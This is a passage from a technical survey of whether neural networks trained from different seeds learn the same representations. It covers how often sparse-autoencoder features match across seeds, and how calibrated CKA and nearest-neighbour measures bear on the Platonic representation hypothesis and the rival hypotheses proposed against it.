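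Most studies then count a pair as shared if its cosine similarity is at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to 45.6 degrees. EleutherAI chose this threshold because it excludes over 99% of the features whose encoder and decoder directions match different partners. The threshold is lenient in a plane, where every direction is within 45 degrees of one of four evenly spaced directions, but strict in a layer with hundreds of dimensions, where even the closest of several thousand random directions falls far below 0.7.

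To compare the spaces that two sets of features span, researchers use principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one space and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest among directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. If $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ are matrices whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the two spaces, then

$$\cos\theta_i = \sigma_i(Q_A^\top Q_B),$$

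where $\sigma_i$ is the $i$-th singular value.

The two methods can give opposite answers. Suppose dictionary A contains the directions $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0.77, 0.64, 0)$, and dictionary B contains $(0, 1, 0)$ and $(-0.64, 0.77, 0)$. The largest absolute cosine between a direction in A and a direction in B is 0.64, so the dictionaries share no features at the 0.7 threshold. But both span the plane of vectors whose third entry is zero. We can use $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$ as the columns of both $Q_A$ and $Q_B$, which makes $Q_A^\top Q_B$ the identity and both principal angles zero.

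Comparing the spaces that features span is uninformative for a whole SAE dictionary. An SAE with 16,384 directions in a 768-dimensional layer normally spans the entire layer, so the principal angles between two such SAEs are all zero, whatever their features are. The comparison is useful only for sets of features that span much less than the layer. Even then, the result should be compared with chance, because the principal angles between two random $r$-dimensional subspaces of a $d$-dimensional space have an average squared cosine of $r/d$.

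### Changing only the SAE's seed

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with 32,768 features on the output of the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and varying only the initial weights. Only 42% of features were shared under the rule described earlier, which requires a cosine of at least 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder direction. EleutherAI's blog post on the same work gives 53%, so the exact share seems to depend on details of the training. The larger SAEs on Llama 3 8B shared only 30%.

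The matched pairs formed two clusters. Shared features had close counterparts that fired in similar contexts, while "orphans" had partners that were usually unrelated in meaning. Some orphans were still easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. A written description predicted its activity well, but its alignment with its assigned partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. A single SAE can therefore miss interpretable features that another SAE finds in the same activations.

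Some features with no match in a second SAE do have one in SAEs trained from other seeds. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added seeds, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted better than one that falls to zero. Overlap between SAEs fell when they made the dictionary larger or let more features fire at once, and rose when they trained longer.

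The type of SAE made a large difference. A TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ strongest features for each token, whereas a ReLU SAE penalises the features' total size. Paulo and Belrose found that TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than ReLU SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Earlier work on GPT-2 had reported that over 90% of features were shared between seeds, but it used smaller dictionaries and ReLU SAEs.

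One explanation for the disagreement between runs is that the training loss has many local minima. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency* (2025) suggests that a larger dictionary may also split one general feature into several narrow ones, and that different seeds may split it differently. It adds that the encoder may fail to find the best sparse code for a vector because it has to compute the code in one simple step.

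### Why one study finds 42% and another 3%

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) report the lowest figures in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, a study of how deleting some of a model's weights changes its features. They trained TopK SAEs on three language models of 1 to 2 billion parameters. Between SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds, only 1.1% to 3.9% of features were mutual nearest neighbours with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

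The mutual-nearest-neighbour rule can't account for much of the gap, even though it sounds stricter than one-to-one assignment. Paulo and Belrose matched almost the same share of features when they replaced the assignment with each feature's best match. Their own rule was also strict because it required the encoders to agree as well as the decoders.

The amount of training data is a more likely cause. Borobia and colleagues extracted activations from 1.5 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the 8 billion that Paulo and Belrose used. They trained for 12,000 or 20,000 steps with batches of 2,048 to 4,096, so each SAE passed over the same activations at least 16 times. On the intact models, the SAEs left 36% to 41% of the variance unexplained, which is poor for SAEs of this kind. There is little reason to expect dictionaries to agree when they have not reached a good solution, so the 3%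 probably reflects these particular SAEs more than the best that SAEs can do.

### The effect of a shared starting point

The same study also shows how much an SAE's initial weights can matter. When Borobia and colleagues compared SAEs from the intact Gemma 3 1B with SAEs from a copy that had 30% of its weights removed, 52% or 67% of features matched, depending on the pruning method. Only about 3% matched between two SAEs trained on the same network, so a difference between networks cannot explain the lower figure.

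Borobia and colleagues interpret the gap as evidence that they were measuring real effects of pruning. However, they used seed 0 as the reference for these comparisons, so the SAEs on the intact and pruned models probably started from the same random weights. That could make their directions match, as suggested earlier for McCann's decoders. It would also explain the paper's most surprising finding, that rare features survive pruning far better than frequent ones. In one condition, 76% of the rarest fifth of features survived but only 15% of the most frequent fifth. A feature that rarely fires receives few updates, so it should stay closer to its starting point. Repeating the comparison with a different SAE seed for each model would test whether shared starting weights explain these results.

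The same problem has affected other work. Paulo and Belrose learned from researchers at DeepMind that every SAE in the public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. They warn that a study matching features across layers with these SAEs probably owed some of its success to the shared seed. *Aligned Training* (2026) also credits shared initialisation for the reported stability of archetypal SAEs, which tie their directions to the data.

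### Stable features carry most of the signal

A single overlap percentage doesn't show whether the same features fail to reappear every time. To find out, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. All used the same billion tokens in the same order, and only the initial weights differed. The researchers took one SAE as the anchor and estimated the probability that its feature $i$ reappears in a new SAE as

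$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95}\mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(e_i^{(0)}, e_j^{(k)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big\},$$

where $e_j^{(k)}$ is the decoder direction of feature $j$ in SAE $k$. This counts the other SAEs that contain a similar direction. One-to-one assignment selected nearly the same matches.

The average probability was about 0.75. Gerasimov and colleagues called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About 52% of features were stable and 10% were unstable. These figures look much better than those of Paulo and Belrose, but the dictionary had only 16,384 features, which is smaller, and only the decoder directions had to match.

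The results again depended on the type of SAE. The table gives some of them for layer 7 of GPT-2, all from SAEs with 16,384 features. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate firing threshold for each feature.

| SAE type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
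| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

ReLU SAEs had almost no unstable features but reconstructed the activations less well. JumpReLU SAEs matched the best TopK reconstruction with about a third as many unstable features, but used more features per token. As Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features in the TopK SAE fell and then levelled off at about 8%.

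Unstable features tended to respond to the surface form of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatically written descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4% for unstable features and 32% for stable ones. Unstable features also fired less often, on an average of 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable features.

To test how much each kind contributes, the researchers removed sets of stable features and, separately, sets with four times as many unstable features. Stable features fired about 2.4 times as often, so the larger sets more than made up for the difference in frequency. Removing the stable features did much more damage than removing the unstable ones, which barely changed the reconstruction and had only a modest effect on GPT-2's next-token predictions.

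Borobia and colleagues reported no such link between matching and importance. Removing a feature that survived pruning had almost the same effect on the output as removing one that didn't. But their test fed the SAE's reconstruction back into the model. That reconstruction missed over a third of the variance, which would disturb the output far more than removing a single feature could, so their result is weak evidence against the GPT-2 result.

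Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled features from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and initialized new SAEs with the features most likely to reappear. After brief further training, these SAEs reconstructed the activations almost as well as ordinary ones. Stable features therefore seem sufficient for most of the reconstruction, though one must first train enough SAEs to identify them.

Features with matching directions may still affect the output differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends also testing whether removing the matched features has the same effect on the output. In the image model DINOv2, the share of pairs that passed this test rose between layers 6 and 11.

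### Do unstable features share a subspace?

When an unstable feature is missing from a new SAE, that SAE may not cover that part of activation space, or it may cover it with different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues argue that the second case is common. They measured effective rank, which estimates how many dimensions a set of vectors fills evenly. Unstable features had an effective rank of 59% to 65% of the layer's width, and stable ones about 80%. The leading directions of one SAE's unstable features also accounted for other SAEs' unstable features nearly as well as those SAEs' own leading directions did.

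This supports the idea of a shared region, but the region is large. It takes up about 460 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions (60%), and a random subspace of that size would capture, on average, 60% of the squared length of any set of vectors. Part of the difference in effective rank would also arise by chance, because there were about five times as many stable features as unstable ones, and a larger random set fills a space more evenly. However, a classifier trained to tell unstable directions from the rest in one SAE worked almost as well on the others, which is harder to attribute to the size of the region.

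Gerasimov and colleagues built a synthetic example to check whether shared subspaces can cause instability. They generated 100 known features in 32 dimensions, 80 of them in general directions and 20 confined to a single plane. Each artificial activation vector was the sum of eight features. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 general features almost perfectly with every seed, but the 20 features in the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25.

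A different choice of directions within the plane probably doesn't fully explain the result, at least if the synthetic test used the standard 0.7 threshold. Any SAE that spread four or more directions evenly around the plane would match every direction in it, so a probability of 0.25 suggests that the SAEs placed very few directions there or learned directions that partly left the plane. The example shows that SAEs have trouble with crowded, low-dimensional sets of features, but it doesn't establish that they recover the shared space cleanly and disagree only about its axes. Gerasimov and colleagues say that the mechanism need not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

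### Invariant atoms

*Invariant Atoms* (Ahtesham and Zhong, 2026) makes the stronger claim that changes in meaning have preferred directions as well as a preferred space. The researchers used 1,400 sentences and questions, each with about 45 edited versions. Some edits changed only the wording, while others changed the meaning, for example by replacing dolphins with whales in a request to describe their conservation. For each of seven language models, the researchers learned 256 directions, called atoms. They trained the atoms to respond as little as possible to changes of wording, and to reconstruct the shift in activations after a change of meaning from at most 32 atoms at a time.

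They then trained the atoms five times per model and compared the results. The table gives the range of averages over the seven models. The subspace score is the average cosine of the principal angles.

| Comparison | Matched atoms, average cosine | Subspace similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Two training runs | 0.659 to 0.770 | 0.809 to 0.890 |
| A run and its starting point | 0.287 to 0.340 | 0.621 to 0.735 |
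| A run and random directions | 0.045 to 0.065 | 0.213 to 0.305 |

The agreement was well above chance, and 24% to 47% of atoms had a near-identical counterpart (cosine above 0.9). But all five runs for each model started from the same 256 directions, the principal components of the training shifts. Ahtesham and Zhong say their results therefore don't show that independent starting points would lead to the same atoms.

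The comparison with the starting point shows only that the atoms moved a long way during training. Five runs with the same starting point, loss and data may move together for much of the way, even if other starting points would lead elsewhere. The researchers have already trained atoms from random directions for another experiment, and on LLaMA these separated meaning from wording about as well as the originals. Matching several such sets against one another would test the claim directly.

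The language model stayed fixed throughout, so the subspace scores reflect the method's reliability and are not evidence that separately trained networks share atoms.

### Comparing features across networks

Decoder directions from different networks can't be compared directly, because each network has its own coordinates. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) instead gave two models the same text and paired each feature of one model's SAE with the feature of the other's whose activity correlated with it most strongly. They then tested whether the paired features were arranged similarly in the two decoders.

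The researchers compared the paired features using two scores, SVCCA and RSA. SVCCA reduces each decoder to its main directions of variation and finds the linear combinations that correlate best across the pairs, so it allows any invertible linear map between the reduced decoders. RSA compares the distances between features in one decoder with those in the other, so it allows rotations but not general linear maps. Between layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when the pairs were shuffled, and RSA was 0.195, compared with 0.0004.

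Both scores are far above chance. The high SVCCA score suggests that a linear map relates the main directions of the two arrangements. The low RSA score means that the distances between features agree only weakly, so a rotation would not bring the arrangements close together. Lan and colleagues compared models of different sizes or versions, so runs that differ only in seed might have higher RSA scores.

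The scores also cover only a selected minority of features. Lan and colleagues discarded pairs that fired mainly on punctuation or spaces, pairs whose strongest tokens had no word in common, and pairs in which several features shared a partner. About 20% of the pairs usually remained, and dropping the punctuation pairs raised the scores significantly. Shuffling the remaining pairs shows that the pairing matters, but not how much structure the discarded features share.

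Within this minority, features about related subjects were often arranged similarly in the two models being compared. For 24 emotion features in Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, SVCCA was 0.83, compared with 0.15 for shuffled pairs. For 21 country features in two generations of Gemma, it was 0.39, compared with 0.17 for shuffled pairs, and the difference was not statistically significant. Models may therefore share more structure for some subjects than for others.

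SAE features can also show how similarly two models arrange their inputs. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) measured how often an input's ten nearest neighbours matched between two models, using random samples of 1,000 inputs. The match was usually closer for sparse features than for the original activations, especially between text and image models. So the full set of SAE features may preserve what models have in common better than the raw activations do, even though individual features are unreliable.

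### Fitting one dictionary to several networks

A joint dictionary removes the need to match separate SAEs. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one SAE that accepts activations from any of several pretrained vision models and can reconstruct the activations of several models at once, so each feature has the same index in every model. The same method could be used to look for a common dictionary between seeds, but their work doesn't establish whether one exists, because their models differ in more than the seed.

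For networks that differ only in seed, researchers could rotate all the runs into a common frame, as in generalised Procrustes analysis, and then fit one SAE to the combined activations. High explained variance alone would not show that the runs share features, because a joint dictionary with 40,000 features could contain ten private dictionaries of 4,000. The SAE in McCann's bracket networks also reconstructed random noise well when the noise had the right covariance.

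Several baselines would make the result easier to interpret. Separate SAEs of the same size would show how much reconstruction accuracy the joint dictionary loses. A joint SAE fitted after random rotations would show how much the alignment contributes, and one fitted to untrained networks would show how much agreement arises without learning. Researchers should also check that each feature fires on the same tokens in every run and that the code computed from one run can reconstruct another run's activations, because a dictionary whose features are each specific to one run would fail both checks.

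### What unstable features reveal about the network

The overlap between two SAEs on the same network sets an upper limit on the overlap we can expect to measure between networks. If two SAEs on one Pythia-160M run share 42% of their features, then a 40% overlap between two separate runs, after a suitable rotation, would be nearly complete agreement as far as SAEs can measure it. Reporting only the 40% would make the networks look much more different than the evidence supports.

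Instability also doesn't prove that the network has no definite features, because a better SAE might find them every time. A shared starting point or a restrictive training method can make a feature stable even if it isn't part of the network's own computation. Still, stability across independent seeds does track something the network has learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, most features became unstable, although automatic descriptions of them could still score highly.

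Supporters of a shared base can reply that their hypothesis doesn't require individual features to match. The axes of $z$ in the shared-base equation are arbitrary, so only the space and the arrangement of inputs within it have meaning. Some concepts may not have natural axes. Lan and colleagues cite earlier findings that features for the months form a circle in GPT-2, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B. Two SAEs could cover such a circle with different directions and still represent the same arrangement of months.

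This reply is sound, but a shared space is a much weaker finding across networks than within one. Two SAEs trained on the same network have to reconstruct the same vectors, so they are likely to cover the same regions. Between networks, a rotation can always map one 50-dimensional subspace exactly onto another, whatever the two contain, so testing whether the runs share anything requires comparing the positions of individual inputs.

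Those positions could also agree in one region and not in another. In the earlier example with six inputs, both runs used the same plane, but one group of three inputs was rotated by 90 degrees in the second run. Comparing the spaces would show perfect agreement, although no single rotation matches both groups. A shared subspace is therefore compatible with both local charts and a shared base.

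## Is the agreement global, or only local?

Researchers can compare two runs without fitting a map between them by measuring how similar every pair of inputs is within each run, then comparing the two sets of similarities. Two runs may place the same texts close together but differ in how far apart they place distant texts. In 2026 several groups disputed whether trained networks agree globally or only locally. Most of their evidence comes from comparing models of different designs, so only part of it applies directly to training seeds.

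### All similarities or only the nearest neighbours

Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ hold two runs' activation vectors for the same $n$ inputs, one row per input, after subtracting each run's average vector. The matrix $K_s = X_sX_s^\top$ then contains the inner product of every pair of inputs in run $s$. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), in its linear form, is the cosine of the angle between the two matrices when each is read as one long vector:

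$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\langle K_1, K_2\rangle}{\lVert K_1\rVert\,\lVert K_2\rVert} = \frac{\lVert X_2^\top X_1\rVert^2}{\lVert X_1^\top X_1\rVert\,\lVert X_2^\top X_2\rVert}.$$

CKA equals 1 when the two runs' inner-product matrices are proportional. Rotating all of a run's vectors, or rescaling them by one factor, leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching them along a single axis changes it. Inputs whose vectors are far from the average have the largest inner products, so they affect the score most.

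Mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap uses only the identity of each input's neighbours. If $N_k^s(i)$ is the set of the $k$ inputs closest to input $i$ in run $s$, then

$$\mathrm{mKNN} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^1(i)\cap N_k^2(i)|}{k}.$$

This score stays the same under any change that preserves the order of distances from each input, and under many larger changes too. Suppose one run places texts on ten topics in ten tight clusters of 100, one for each topic, and another run has the same clusters in a different arrangement. With $k = 10$ the overlap is 1, even though the topics that are close together in one run are far apart in the other.

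Neither score tests the shared-base hypothesis exactly. The hypothesis lets each run have its own matrix $A_s$, which can stretch some coordinates of the base more than others, so both scores can be below 1 even for two runs that share a base perfectly. Both scores can also be high when no single map relates the runs. In the earlier example of six inputs, where one group rotates by a quarter turn, CKA is 0.995 and the overlap with $k = 2$ is 1.

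### The Platonic hypothesis

Huh and colleagues made the strongest claim for a shared base in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). They proposed that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on one statistical model of reality, whatever their design, data or objective, even when one network processes images and another processes text.

Their main evidence came from 1,024 captioned pictures. For each pair of a vision model and a language model, they compared a picture's ten nearest neighbours in one with its caption's ten nearest neighbours in the other, and reported the overlap for the best-matching pair of layers. The overlap was higher for more capable models. They compared different models, not seeds of one model. If such different networks did converge on one geometry, two seeds of one network should too, but if they didn't, the question about seeds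 would remain open.

The evidence is also weaker than the claim. Shi and colleagues point out that convergence on one model of reality implies agreement on all distances, but neighbour overlap tests only which points are near each other. Huh and colleagues themselves saw only a very weak trend with CKA, according to a passage quoted in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*.

### Subtracting agreement by chance

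Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger models can get higher scores without having more in common. If we pair the inputs of two models at random, the average neighbour overlap is $k/(n-1)$, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs, whatever the models. For CKA, Shi and colleagues give the average as

$$\frac{\sqrt{r_1 r_2}}{n-1},$$

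where $r_s$ is the effective number of dimensions in model $s$, which is high when variance spreads evenly over many directions. With 1,024 inputs, two models with 100 effective dimensions each would score about 0.10 by chance, and two with 400 would score 0.39. Searching for the best pair of layers inflates the score further. A model with 32 layers and one with 24 offer 768 pairs, and the best of 768 chance scores is higher than a typical one.

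To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs of one model many times and recomputed the score after each shuffle. The 95th percentile of the results serves as a threshold $c$, and the calibrated score is

$$s_{\mathrm{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-c}{1-c},\,0\right).$$

For example, a raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.20. When the reported score is a maximum over layers, the calibration applies each shuffle to all layers of the model at once and takes the maximum again, so the threshold also accounts for the search over layers. In tests on independent random matrices, raw CKA rose with the width and the number of layers, but the calibrated score did not.

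Gröger and colleagues then repeated the comparison of Huh and colleagues on 204 pairs of vision and language models. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. It lowered the correlation for the distance left after a Procrustes rotation from 0.89 to 0.39, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A variant of CKA that gives weight only to nearby inputs showed no agreement after calibration, so the models shared neighbours but not even local distances. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared neighbourhoods rather than a shared global geometry.

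These correlations measure how regularly a score rises with capability, not how high it is, so a model family could have a high CKA at every size and no trend. Two seeds of one network have the same width and depth, so chance inflates every comparison between seeds about equally, but it can still make the agreement look too high. If two Pythia-70m runs each had 100 effective dimensions, their CKA on 500 unrelated texts would average 0.20 by chance.

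### Relations or distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) objects that neighbour overlap and CKA differ in two ways. Neighbour overlap is local and uses no distances, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. Comparing them therefore can't show whether scale or the use of distances is responsible for a difference in their results.

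To separate the two, You and colleagues needed a global measure without distances, and they used the minimum spanning tree. This is the set of $n-1$ links that connects all $n$ inputs with the smallest total length. Their score is the share of links that the trees of two models have in common. They then added distances back gradually, at both scales, by giving each shared link or neighbour pair a weight of

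$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_1 - \log D_2|}{\tau}\right).$$

$D_1$ and $D_2$ are the distances between the two inputs in the first and second models, each divided by the 90th percentile of that model's distances, and $\tau$ sets the tolerance.

After calibration, tree overlap generally rose with model capability, as neighbour overlap did. When You et al. also required distances to agree, the scores fell and the trend flattened at both scales. They conclude that networks converge on relations more than on distances, and that these shared relations extend beyond local neighbourhoods.

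The stricter settings require almost identical distances, though. With $\tau = 1$, a link whose length differs by 10% between models keeps 91% of its weight. With $\tau = 0.01$, it keeps less than 0.01%, and even a 1% difference removes 63% of the weight. With $\tau = 0.0001$, a 1% difference removes practically all of it. The flat trend at these settings is therefore weak evidence against a looser agreement on distances.

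Shi and colleagues doubt that the minimum spanning tree measures much global structure. Every such tree links each input to its nearest neighbour. Across 136 pairs of vision and language models, these links made up about 88% of the links that two trees shared, so the score mostly repeats nearest-neighbour overlap. The remaining links, which join one cluster to another, matched more often than chance in at least 93% of pairs. It is unresolved whether they match better in larger models.

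The distances in these models differ mainly pair by pair, not through a common distortion. If two models ranked all distances alike but stretched them differently, one increasing curve would convert one model's distances into the other's. This would be a simple explanation for why the models agree better on neighbours than on distances, but the best such curve explained only about 0.1% more of the discrepancy than a straight line did.

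*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* offers another explanation. It models an activation vector as

$$f(x) = A\,(Z(x)\odot M(x)) + \eta(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ lists which attributes an input has, $M(x)$ gives the strength of each, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, $A$ assigns each attribute a direction and $\eta$ is noise. Only $Z$ is the same in every model. Suppose that one text about sea animals shares two attributes with a second text and none with a third. The second text will be closer to it in every model, provided that the strengths stay within bounds, the directions are nearly perpendicular and the noise is small. But the exact distances will depend on each model's strengths. This would be a shared base of a looser kind than the one defined earlier, because the strengths vary with both the input and the run and no fixed matrix can absorb them.

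### How calibration can remove a trend

In an October paper, Shi and colleagues also challenge the main evidence for the Aristotelian hypothesis. They argue that calibrating a maximum over layers can remove a real trend in CKA. The layers with the highest chance level tend to set the threshold for such a maximum, and these need not be the layers where the two models agree best.

For example, suppose a small model's best CKA is 0.40 and its threshold is 0.20, so its calibrated score is 0.25. A larger model's best CKA is 0.50, but another of its layers has many effective dimensions and raises the threshold to 0.40. Its calibrated score is 0.17, lower than the small model's. If the chance level at the layer that scored 0.50 is 0.20, calibrating at that layer alone would give 0.375, and the score would still rise with model size.

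Shi and colleagues measured the effect in four families of language models. The trend in the table is the rank correlation between a language model's size and its best CKA with a vision model, averaged over vision models.

| Language models | Parameters | Trend in raw CKA | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
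| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.07 to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The thresholds followed the highest chance level in all four families. In Pythia, the raw score grew faster than the threshold and the trend survived. When Shi and colleagues chose the middle or last layer in advance instead of searching for the best one, calibrated CKA kept the sign of its trend in every family. They therefore consider global convergence an open question. This is a fair reading, because their results weaken the evidence against it but provide little evidence for it, since LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have only three sizes each. The explanation is also incomplete, because calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum also reversed the trend on LLaMA-1, which they had predicted wouldn't happen.

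Huh and colleagues clipped extreme activation values before scaling each vector to unit length. When Shi and colleagues left out the clipping, the BLOOMZ trends at the middle layer reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. A trend that depends so heavily on one preprocessing step is weak support for any general hypothesis about convergence, including the Aristotelian one.

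### Runs that differ only in their seed

The most relevant of these experiments compares pairs of Pythia-410M models trained from different seeds. Shi and colleagues measured neighbour overlap on sets of 256 to 16,384 captioned pictures, always using ten neighbours. In a larger set, the ten nearest neighbours lie closer to each input, so their overlap tests agreement on a finer scale. For vision and language models, the median overlap fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the set grew, although it rose from about 2 to 14 times the chance level. For the four pairs of Pythia models, the median slope implies a fall of only about 4% over the same 64-fold increase in set size.

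Different seeds of one model therefore agree on fine distinctions about as well as on coarse ones, unlike models of different kinds. But the slope doesn't measure how high the overlap is, and it fits both hypotheses. Shi and colleagues conjecture that overlap levels off above zero whenever a smooth map joins two representations. If they are right, the slope would be level whether the map is a single matrix for all inputs or a smooth map that needs a different matrix in each region.

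They also tested their theorem about linear autoencoders by training one many times. The network turns an input $x$ into $Ex$ and rebuilds it as $WEx$, so an encoder weight of 2 with a decoder weight of 0.5 works as well as weights of 1 and 1, and each run can stretch the hidden layer along different directions without changing the output. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps the matrix $EE^\top - W^\top W$ at its initial value, so the imbalance the seed creates between encoder and decoder persists throughout training. Weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the weights, removes this imbalance. In the example, the penalty is $2^2 + 0.5^2 = 4.25$ for the unbalanced weights and $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$ for the balanced ones, so all runs settle on the balanced solution.

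The experiments supported this. Without weight decay, none of 48 pairs of runs met the preset tolerances for neighbours, distances or CKA, whatever the amount of training data. With unlimited data, none of 500 pairs did. With weight decay, runs agreed reliably on all three from 4,096 training examples onward. From that size on, runs also agreed reliably on the subspace of the input that the hidden layer keeps, with or without weight decay.

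In this case, the shared-base equation holds but both similarity scores fail to detect it. Runs that reach the best solution on the same training data differ only by an invertible matrix, so they share one base. However, the matrix stretches some directions enough to change even which points are nearest neighbours. A low CKA between two seeds is therefore not evidence for local charts unless a general linear map also fails to align them.

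The result was milder in trained image classifiers. Shi and colleagues trained networks on 250,000 small pictures and compared the nine coordinates from which each network's last layer computes its class scores. With weight decay, all 96 pairs of runs agreed on neighbours and distances to within the tolerance. Without it, all 96 pairs still agreed on neighbours, contrary to the prediction that this agreement would be unreliable. Their distances, however, differed by more than their outputs did. Theory gives the strongest reason to expect agreement in the last layer, so these figures probably overstate how well the middle layers match.

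### Agreement before any training

Shuffling the inputs controls for chance agreement, but two networks can also agree because they share a design and process the same text. Usama and Chang (2026) tested for this in *Convergence Without Understanding* by comparing networks with random weights, using 14 language models from eight families and 800 reasoning problems. Average CKA was 0.864 for the untrained versions and 0.612 for the trained ones, while neighbour overlap, with five neighbours, was 0.592 and 0.435 respectively.

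Usama and Chang conclude that much of the apparent convergence comes from the transformer architecture, and that training makes models less similar. Their results support the first point well. Two random sets of five neighbours among 800 problems would overlap by about 0.6%, so calibration by shuffling would remove almost none of the 0.592 overlap between untrained networks.

A likely reason is that an untrained transformer gives each token a random vector and spreads its attention almost evenly over the text. The vector at the last token is then roughly an average of the random vectors for the tokens before it. In a wide layer these random vectors are nearly perpendicular, so two problems that share many words get similar vectors in any untrained network.

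The second point is less secure, because a lower score after training doesn't mean that the networks share less of what matters. Untrained networks may agree closely on something simple, such as which words two problems have in common, while trained networks agree less closely on something much richer. The 14 models also differ in their training data and design, so we can't tell from the drop what training does to two seeds of one model. In the seeds that de Varda and colleagues compared, the distances between sentences instead became more alike during training, at least in the two largest Pythia sizes.

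Any comparison of seeds needs this untrained baseline, though, because two seeds share the same architecture. A CKA of 0.8 between trained runs would mean little if the same two networks scored 0.86 before training. The problem should be smaller for comparisons between vision and language models, because the two networks process different inputs and share no words that could produce the agreement.

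Agreement also varied greatly with depth. Usama and Chang divided each model at the first layer where a simple classifier could predict better than chance whether the model's answer would be correct. CKA averaged 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. Roeder and colleagues had found nearly the opposite in GPT-2, where the last hidden layer matched best. However, their measure allowed any linear map between models, and all their models predicted the same set of tokens. Usama and Chang compared models with different vocabularies and used CKA, which ignores only differences in rotation and uniform scaling. Late layers may therefore share content that CKA misses, as the linear autoencoders did.

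### Are the differences noise?

High agreement between models is not a reliable sign that they have represented something correctly. Usama and Chang found that their models were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (CKA of 0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830), although the pattern was reversed in mathematics. The first result fits poorly with the idea that networks converge on one correct model of reality, which implies that whatever they don't share is error.

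In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) argue that each system's representation suits its own constraints, which for a neural network include its architecture, data and objective. On this view, systems agree where their constraints overlap, and their differences are useful adaptations rather than noise. The name comes from an animal's Umwelt, the part of the world it can sense and act on. Bees, for example, see ultraviolet light but not red, which helps them find flowers. As evidence, Bosch and colleagues cite systematic differences between species, between people, and between people and networks. For instance, most image classifiers rely heavily on texture, while people rely on shape.

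The hypothesis explains differences between designs better than differences between seeds. Two runs that differ only in seed share the same architecture, data and objective, so the hypothesis predicts that they will agree closely. Neither run has a special environment that its private features could be adapted to. Bosch and colleagues do list random initialisation among the causes of systematic differences between networks, and they allow for several equally good solutions. The seed might then determine which solution a run reaches, but the resulting difference would be harmless rather than adaptive.

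*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* also gives some direct evidence for noise. It compared large language models with text-embedding models on common English words and found closer agreement on more frequent words. The shortfall in agreement shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of a word's frequency, as the error of an average does when the sample grows. If the same is true of runs with different seeds, they should differ most on rare words and topics, and more training data should bring them closer. But more data needn't have this effect, since no amount of it removed the differences between the linear autoencoders trained without weight decay.

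### Charts within a single network

A single network might also need several coordinate systems. Javidnia tested this by building an atlas of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, with clusters of activations as its charts. He took about 200,000 token activations from layer 16, using encyclopaedia articles, web text and program code, and divided them into 128 clusters. Each cluster's local axes are its 32 leading principal directions, out of the layer's 3,072 dimensions.

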